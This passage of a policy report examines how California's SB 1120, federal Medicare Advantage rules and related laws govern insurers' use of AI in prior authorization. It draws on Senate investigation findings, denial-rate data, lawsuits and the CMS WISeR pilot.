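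Accounts of the case often mention a 90% error rate. Potter (2026), in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New*, describes how the figure returned in social media posts that September. It does not establish that nH Predict is wrong about nine patients in ten. No court has found that, and the figure is hard to interpret without a definition of error. If it counts denials overturned on appeal, it leaves out every patient who did not appeal, and those who do appeal probably have stronger cases than average. A reversal could also reflect new medical records rather than a bad prediction.

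The case was still pending in late September 2026, and the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota had not decided whether UnitedHealth broke its promise. The court's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) reset the deadlines for evidence and for the plaintiffs' request to sue on behalf of a class. The plaintiffs say the class overpaid for its insurance, given what UnitedHealth did. UnitedHealth wanted to add a defense under the filed-rate doctrine, which generally bars courts from second-guessing rates filed with a regulator. In the *Plaintiffs Response to Motion to Amend* (2026), dated 17 August, the plaintiffs objected that UnitedHealth could have raised the defense months earlier.

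### Self-funded employer plans

Many employers pay their workers' medical claims themselves and hire an insurer only to process them. The Employee Retirement Income Security Act of 1974 (ERISA), the federal law on employee benefits, keeps SB 1120 from covering these self-funded plans.

Under 29 U.S.C. § 1144, ERISA overrides state laws that relate to employee benefit plans, but not state laws that regulate insurance. If an employer buys a policy from an insurer, California can regulate that insurer, and SB 1120 protects the employees. ERISA also bars states from treating the employer's plan itself as an insurance company. In *FMC Corp. v. Holliday* (1990), the U.S. Supreme Court held that, as a result, states cannot apply their insurance laws to self-funded plans. This is true even if the employer hires an insurer to run the plan, so two people whose cards carry the same insurer's logo may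 have different rights when software reviews their care.

ERISA generally does not cover self-funded plans run by governments and churches, so it does not protect them from state law. But SB 1120 would apply to them only if they counted as health care service plans or insurers under California law.

Patients in self-funded plans and Medicare Advantage both lose state protection, but federal rules give patients in self-funded plans less in its place. The Labor Department's claims regulation, 29 CFR § 2560.503-1, requires an employer's health plan to consult a health professional when a patient appeals a denial that involved medical judgment. Unlike the 2024 rule, it does not require a consultation for the first denial, so patients who do not appeal are not guaranteed one.

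### Where the regimes overlap

SB 1120 and the 2024 rule cover different plans, but a federal ban on discrimination reaches plans in both groups. Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act prohibits discrimination in health programs that receive federal money. HHS issued regulations under it on 6 May 2024, and 45 CFR § 92.210 applies the ban to "patient care decision support tools", which HHS explained include tools for prior authorization and medical-necessity review.

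CDI's guidance lists the section 1557 regulation among the HHS rules on AI that SB 1120 requires insurers to follow. As CDI described it in May 2025, the regulation forbids discrimination by race, color, national origin, sex, age or disability in the use of these tools. Companies must also keep looking for the risk of such discrimination and reduce any they find.

The regulation applies to insurers that receive federal money, whatever type of plan they offer. It covers an insurer that receives federal tax credits for customers who buy coverage through Covered California, the state's insurance marketplace. Medicare Advantage and Medi-Cal plans should also be covered, because the regulation's definition of federal funding includes HHS payments made to an insurer on a person's behalf. If a company's main business is health care, the regulation applies to all its operations, which can include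 administering coverage as well as selling it. It may therefore apply to software that an insurer runs for a self-funded employer, which SB 1120 cannot reach.

In its guidance, CDI requires only insurers that receive federal money to comply with the federal regulation. It tells other insurers only that nothing prohibits them from complying. This suggests that SB 1120 gives California a second way to enforce federal AI rules against companies already bound by them, without extending those rules to anyone else.

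Insurers may have blurred these boundaries. Molina Healthcare of California's *Senate Bill (SB) 1120 (Becker) Health Care Coverage* (2024), a bulletin to doctors and other providers in the company's network, described its notice of the new law as "applicable to all lines of business". A doctor could easily conclude that SB 1120 protected Medicare Advantage patients. Molina may have chosen to use one review process for everyone, but the bulletin does not state such a policy, and a company's notice cannot extend a state law to plans that federal law bars it from regulating.

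The phrase looks like standard wording. Molina Healthcare of California used it again for a batch of new laws in its *2025 Senate Bill and Assembly Bill Mandate Updates* (2025). According to DMHC's letter, two of those laws, AB 1842 on addiction medicines and SB 1320 on mental health care, exclude Medi-Cal plans. The bulletin also listed expected length of life and quality of life among SB 1120's forbidden grounds for discrimination, although the Assembly had removed that list before the bill passed. Molina was more precise in its *2025 CA Signed Legislations* (2025), which marked each new law as applying to Medi-Cal, marketplace plans or both, and none as applying to Medicare Advantage.

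## What Congress has asked for and what the denial figures show

Since 2023, members of Congress have repeatedly asked CMS to examine the software behind Medicare Advantage denials and to collect better data on what plans deny. CMS issued a memo in February 2024, and it has also audited plans and required more reporting. But insurers still do not have to report whether software played a part in a denial, so the published figures include denial rates but very little information about how insurers make those decisions.

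### The requests to CMS

Concern about wrongful denials came before concern about AI. In 2022, HHS's Office of Inspector General published a study of requests that Medicare Advantage insurers had denied in 2019. Its main finding, as summarized in the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *Refusal of Recovery* (2024), was that insurers should have approved 13% of the prior authorization requests they denied. At that rate, they would have wrongly denied 84,812 requests over the year. Post-acute care was among the areas where these errors were most likely, and insurers often claimed that a patient could manage with less intensive care. They had a financial reason to do so, since in 2022 traditional Medicare paid an average of about $14,650 for a stay in a skilled nursing facility and $1,907 for 30 days of home health visits.

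The Senate subcommittee held a hearing on Medicare Advantage denials on 17 May 2023 and opened an inquiry the same day. In a prediction included in the hearing record, naviHealth, the company behind nH Predict, projected 16.6 days of care for a patient who entered a skilled nursing facility on 3 June 2019, based on "similar patients". According to the patient's lawyer, naviHealth issued a denial on day 17. The timing is suspicious, but this is a single case, and a reviewer could have looked at the patient's records and reached the same answer.

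About 30 House members, led by Representatives Judy Chu and Jerrold Nadler, wrote to CMS on 3 November 2023, Fierce Healthcare reported. They wanted plans to report their denials by type of service, with reasons, and to attest that their coverage guidelines were no stricter than traditional Medicare's. They also asked CMS to compare the software's "guidance" with plans' decisions, according to the American Hospital Association (2023). That comparison would have been especially useful because it would show how often reviewers depart from the software's recommendations.

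Representative Chris Pappas also wrote to CMS later that month, asking for strong oversight of AI in prior authorization, according to his office's *Pappas Raises Concern About Improper Use of AI by Medicare Advantage Providers* (2023). Ten senators raised the issue of AI algorithms in a broader letter on 4 March 2024, a month after the CMS memo, according to the law firm Akin Gump's *Bicameral Group of Democrats Issue Letter to HHS and CMS* (2024).

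The memo did not satisfy Chu and Nadler. On 25 June 2024, they were among more than 50 members of both chambers who wrote to CMS, asking it to review the tools already in use and create an approval process for them. Senator Elizabeth Warren and the Republican Senator Mike Braun also signed. The group argued that plans could not escape oversight by calling the tools "mere 'guidance'", according to The Hill's *Bipartisan lawmakers call for increased AI oversight in Medicare Advantage coverage decisions*. In their analysis of SB 1120, staff of California's Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described the letter as a call to keep AI tools out of coverage denials until CMS had completed a systematic review. But in a sentence quoted by The Hill, the members asked for less, saying that short of a complete ban, CMS should "limit their use" until it had evaluated them.

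CMS told The Hill that it would respond to the members. Either request would have gone well beyond the 2024 rule, which lets CMS look into a plan's software but does not require anyone to approve it before the plan uses it.

### The Senate report on post-acute care

Senator Richard Blumenthal's majority staff published the results of the subcommittee's inquiry on 17 October 2024. They had reviewed more than 280,000 pages from UnitedHealthcare, Humana and CVS, which owns Aetna. The three companies covered nearly 60% of Medicare Advantage enrollees. The staff also obtained each company's denial rates for 2019 through 2022 by type of post-acute facility, data that CMS did not have. These facilities include inpatient rehabilitation facilities, which provide intensive therapy, and long-term acute care hospitals, which treat patients who remain critically ill for a long time.

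| Prior authorization requests denied | UnitedHealthcare | Humana | CVS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled nursing, 2019 | 1.4% | 7.1% | 18.8% |
| Skilled nursing, 2022 | 12.6% | 6.3% | 19.7% |
| Inpatient rehabilitation, 2019 | 43.6% | 55.4% | 39.3% |
| Inpatient rehabilitation, 2022 | 71.4% | 51.3% | 48.1% |
| Long-term acute care, 2019 | 53.7% | 57.3% | 61.7% |
| Long-term acute care, 2022 | 83.7% | 61.4% | 72.5% |

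UnitedHealthcare's post-acute denial rate rose the most, from 8.7% of requests in 2019 (about 22,000 denials) to 22.7% in 2022 (nearly 75,000). Its denial rate for all types of care barely changed, from 7.3% to 7.6%. Regulators saw only the overall rate, so they would have missed the increase in post-acute denials.

The staff's best-known finding, that Humana denied post-acute care in 2022 at more than 16 times its overall denial rate, is weaker. The ratio was about three for the other two companies, but the facility figures imply that all three denied roughly a quarter of post-acute requests that year. Humana's ratio is so high mainly because it denied very few other requests. An insurer can lower its overall denial rate by requiring prior authorization for routine services that it nearly always approves.

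The companies rejected the report, according to Fierce Healthcare's *UnitedHealth, CVS and Humana increasingly deploy AI and deny post-acute care claims*. UnitedHealthcare said the staff had ignored CMS criteria that require greater scrutiny of post-acute care. CVS objected that many of the documents were outdated or drafts, and said it had recently received a perfect score in a CMS audit of its compliance with the 2024 rule. Humana called the report partisan and said Blumenthal's staff had refused to correct errors it had pointed out. The audit result counts in CVS's favor, but it concerns a later period than the denials in the report.

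### What the documents show about automation

UnitedHealthcare's denials rose while it was automating its reviews, but the documents do not prove that software caused the increase. The company moved its Medicare Advantage post-acute reviews to naviHealth in 2021, and 2022 was the first full year after the move. A naviHealth presentation from January 2022 describes a coordinator using nH Predict "to determine optimal" placement for a hospital patient. UnitedHealthcare told the staff that the presentation was wrong if it meant the algorithm decided on admissions.

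The other two companies show that denial rates can be high without AI. CVS was already denying almost a fifth of skilled nursing requests in 2019, two years before it deployed an AI product to cut spending in those facilities. Humana's denial rate for long-term acute care hospitals rose by 54% between 2020 and 2022. The staff linked the increase to training sessions in late 2021, where more than 100 reviewers heard that these hospitals were a "high cost intervention". They found no documents indicating that predictive software was responsible. The 2020 rate was also a pandemic low, and the 2022 rate was only about four percentage points above that of 2019.

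A UnitedHealthcare test from early 2021 is better evidence that software can affect what human reviewers do. The company tried a model that approved some requests automatically and left the rest for staff. Committee minutes record "faster handle times" and "an increase in adverse determination rate", and the committee tentatively approved the model. According to the minutes, the rate rose because reviewers found evidence against approval that the original review had missed. That may be true, and some of the extra denials may have been correct, but clinicians made these denials, and they made them more often when they worked with the model.

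CVS's experiments show how a program that can only approve requests may still affect how many patients are denied. In 2019, CVS tested a model on nearly half a million past Medicare Advantage requests at two settings, one that maximized automatic approvals and one that maximized savings. CVS counted an approval as a "mistake" if its staff thought the request should have been denied. The mistake rate was 2.1% at the first setting and 1.5% at the second. That difference was enough to turn a net saving of about $3.6 million at the second setting into a loss of more than $400,000 at the first. Even at the setting that maximized savings, the mistake rate for post-acute admissions was 5.2%, about ten times that for acute hospital admissions. CVS staff then suggested automatically approving only 2% of post-acute requests, compared with 12.2% across Medicare Advantage.

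CVS did not use these early models to decide real admissions, and it had a legitimate reason to avoid approving care that did not meet the criteria. But the example shows a gap in both SB 1120 and the 2024 rule. A company can set its software to approve cheap care quickly and send expensive care to a human reviewer, who may be under pressure to deny it. This complies with the ban on denials by software because the reviewer makes any denial.

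CVS's estimates suggest why a company might do this. In October 2022, CVS calculated that automating up to 174,000 reviews of hospital and other inpatient admissions would save at most $13.3 million in staff costs. Its 225,000 denials of such admissions had saved $2.5 billion in medical costs. Both savings estimates cover all of CVS's insurance business, not just Medicare Advantage.

The staff recommended that CMS collect denial data by type of service, audit insurers whose denials rose sharply, and require plans' review committees to keep predictive software from unduly influencing reviewers. CMS replied that it was reviewing the report and would make any policy changes through rulemaking. Later that month, Wyden, Neal and Pallone (2024), three senior Democrats, cited the investigation in a letter to CMS about insurers' reliance on AI.

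On the first recommendation, CMS has started a voluntary pilot, and the administration intends to make more detailed reporting mandatory from the 2027 plan year. CMS had already considered making insurers disclose the AI tools behind a decision, but declined in a February 2024 rule because it judged that the value did not outweigh the extra work for insurers.

### The WISeR pilot in traditional Medicare

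Traditional Medicare rarely required prior authorization before January 2026, when CMS began testing it with the help of AI. The Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) model is a six-year trial in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. It covers 13 services, including epidural injections for back pain, that the Trump administration considers prone to fraud or misuse. *Medicare's AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays* (Tahir, 2026) reports that the administration also hopes to save money and spare patients unsafe or unneeded care.

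In its pilot of prior authorization for traditional Medicare, CMS works with private companies that specialize in AI and machine learning, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Lawmakers question adding prior authorization for traditional Medicare services*. A doctor submits a request, the company decides on it, and the doctor receives a tracking number and can submit a claim. Neither SB 1120 nor the 2024 rule covers traditional Medicare, so any requirement that a clinician make the denials has to come from elsewhere, such as CMS's terms for the pilot.

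In August 2025, before the WISeR pilot started, a group of House Democrats led by Representatives Ami Bera and Suzan DelBene asked HHS to reconsider it. The Office of Rep. Ami Bera (2025) pointed out that HHS had announced the pilot only days after promoting a voluntary promise by insurers to reduce prior authorization.

The first accounts from patients and doctors were negative, and some people in the pilot states called the program "horrendous". Tahir described Bill Curry, an Oklahoma rancher who drives two and a half hours to Oklahoma City for each spinal injection. In February, he arrived to learn that he needed approval first, and he had to return about a month later. His clinic then wanted him to come a third time to fill out a form. The approval requirement itself seems to have caused Curry's trouble, so it might have been just as bad if people had done all the reviewing.

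On 22 June 2026, Democrats asked the CMS administrator, Mehmet Oz, for data on how well the pilot was working, according to Bloomberg Law's *Democrats Press Oz for Transparency on AI Medicare Denials* (2026). One dispute was over how to measure delay. In their letter, published by the Office of Rep. Suzan DelBene (2026), the lawmakers cited a reported turnaround of up to about three days, but thought it counted only the time the company took to decide. They noted that a doctor may wait longer for the tracking number. They asked for the average, median and full spread of decision times in each state. The spread matters because the average can be low even when a small number of patients wait for weeks.

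### What the denial figures leave out

In July 2026, after the HHS inspector general published two new reports, Blumenthal and the Republican Senator Josh Hawley wrote again to the three Medicare Advantage insurers. *Blumenthal & Hawley Press Medicare Advantage Insurers About Refusal of Care* (Office of Sen. Richard Blumenthal) includes their letter to Humana, and the parallel letter to CVS is dated 14 July (Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, 2026). According to the inspector general, Humana denied 72% of requests for inpatient rehabilitation, while 16 smaller insurers denied an average of 41%. Humana also denied 13.5% of skilled nursing requests, more than double its 2022 rate.

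The senators used these figures to question the insurers' claims that they had cut back prior authorization since the staff report. The dates do not support that use, because the skilled nursing figure is for June 2024, four months before the report came out. The figure is more informative about the 2024 rule, which had been in force for five months by then. Humana's chief financial officer told investors in January 2024 that the company expected to approve more inpatient requests because of the new requirements. Humana's denial rate for skilled nursing was nevertheless higher than before the rule, although it might have been higher still without it.

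Blumenthal and Hawley also asked each company for a list of its AI tools, any complaints about them, and its policies for protecting clinicians from undue influence by software. They asked whether it was still company policy that AI could not make a final denial. The companies had until 28 July to answer.

The broadest recent figures come from *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026), by KFF, formerly the Kaiser Family Foundation. It collects the 2025 prior authorization results that large insurers had to post on their websites by 31 March 2026.

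| Type of coverage, 2025 | Standard requests denied | Urgent requests denied | Appealed standard denials overturned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare Advantage | 12% | 10% | 67% |
| Medicaid managed care | 14% | 12% | 47% |
| Affordable Care Act plans on the federal marketplace | 18% | 16% | 43% |

Patients appeal few denials, so the last column does not give the share of all denials that were wrong. Medicare Advantage plans may reverse more of their decisions because any denial they uphold on appeal goes automatically to an independent reviewer. The other two types of coverage have no such automatic review.

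KFF's Medicare Advantage denial rates of 7.4% for 2022 and 12% for 2025 also do not show that denials jumped, because KFF calculated them differently. The 2022 figure is the share of all 46 million requests that insurers denied in full or in part. For 2025, KFF weighted each company's denial rate by its enrollment, since the new requirement does not make insurers post their numbers of requests. This probably raises the average, because it gives less influence than weighting by requests would to companies with more requests per enrollee, which tended to deny a smaller share of them in KFF's earlier research.

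Even a single company's denial rate can be hard to determine. UnitedHealthcare reported on its website that it approved 95% of Medicare Advantage requests, according to KFF's *Insurers’ Prior Authorization Data Offers Little Insight*. In the August analysis, KFF found that UnitedHealthcare's parent company had denied 17% of standard requests. The two figures are presumably based on different sets of requests.

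These data help little in judging SB 1120. The marketplace figures exclude states that run their own marketplaces, including California, and federal law does not require other commercial plans to publish such data. The Medicaid figures do include L.A. Care, a California plan that denied only 2% of standard requests, but it is unclear whether SB 1120's software requirements apply to Medi-Cal plans yet. None of the measures, required or optional, shows whether software was involved, though KFF thinks that median response times of about a day partly reflect the growing use of technology.

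A bill in Congress, the Improving Seniors' Timely Access to Care Act of 2025, would address that omission for Medicare Advantage. For certain requests, plans would have to report how many they approved or denied through technology such as AI, and HHS would publish the results. The bill had not become law when KFF described it in August 2026. The figures would depend heavily on whether a denial "through" technology includes one that software recommended and a clinician signed.

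Assemblymember Liz Ortega introduced California's Assembly Bill 682, sponsored by the California Nurses Association, on 14 February 2025. As introduced, the bill called for health plans to report every month how many claims they had processed and denied, the reasons for the denials, the results of appeals, and how many claims they had processed with AI or predictive algorithms, according to her office's *Asm. Liz Ortega Introduces Bill Requiring Public Reports*.

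Counting every claim that software helped process would be more useful in California than counting denials made by software. SB 1120 prohibits those denials, so a plan would be unlikely to report them. To see whether software makes denials more likely, regulators would also need the denial rates for claims processed with it and for similar claims processed without it.
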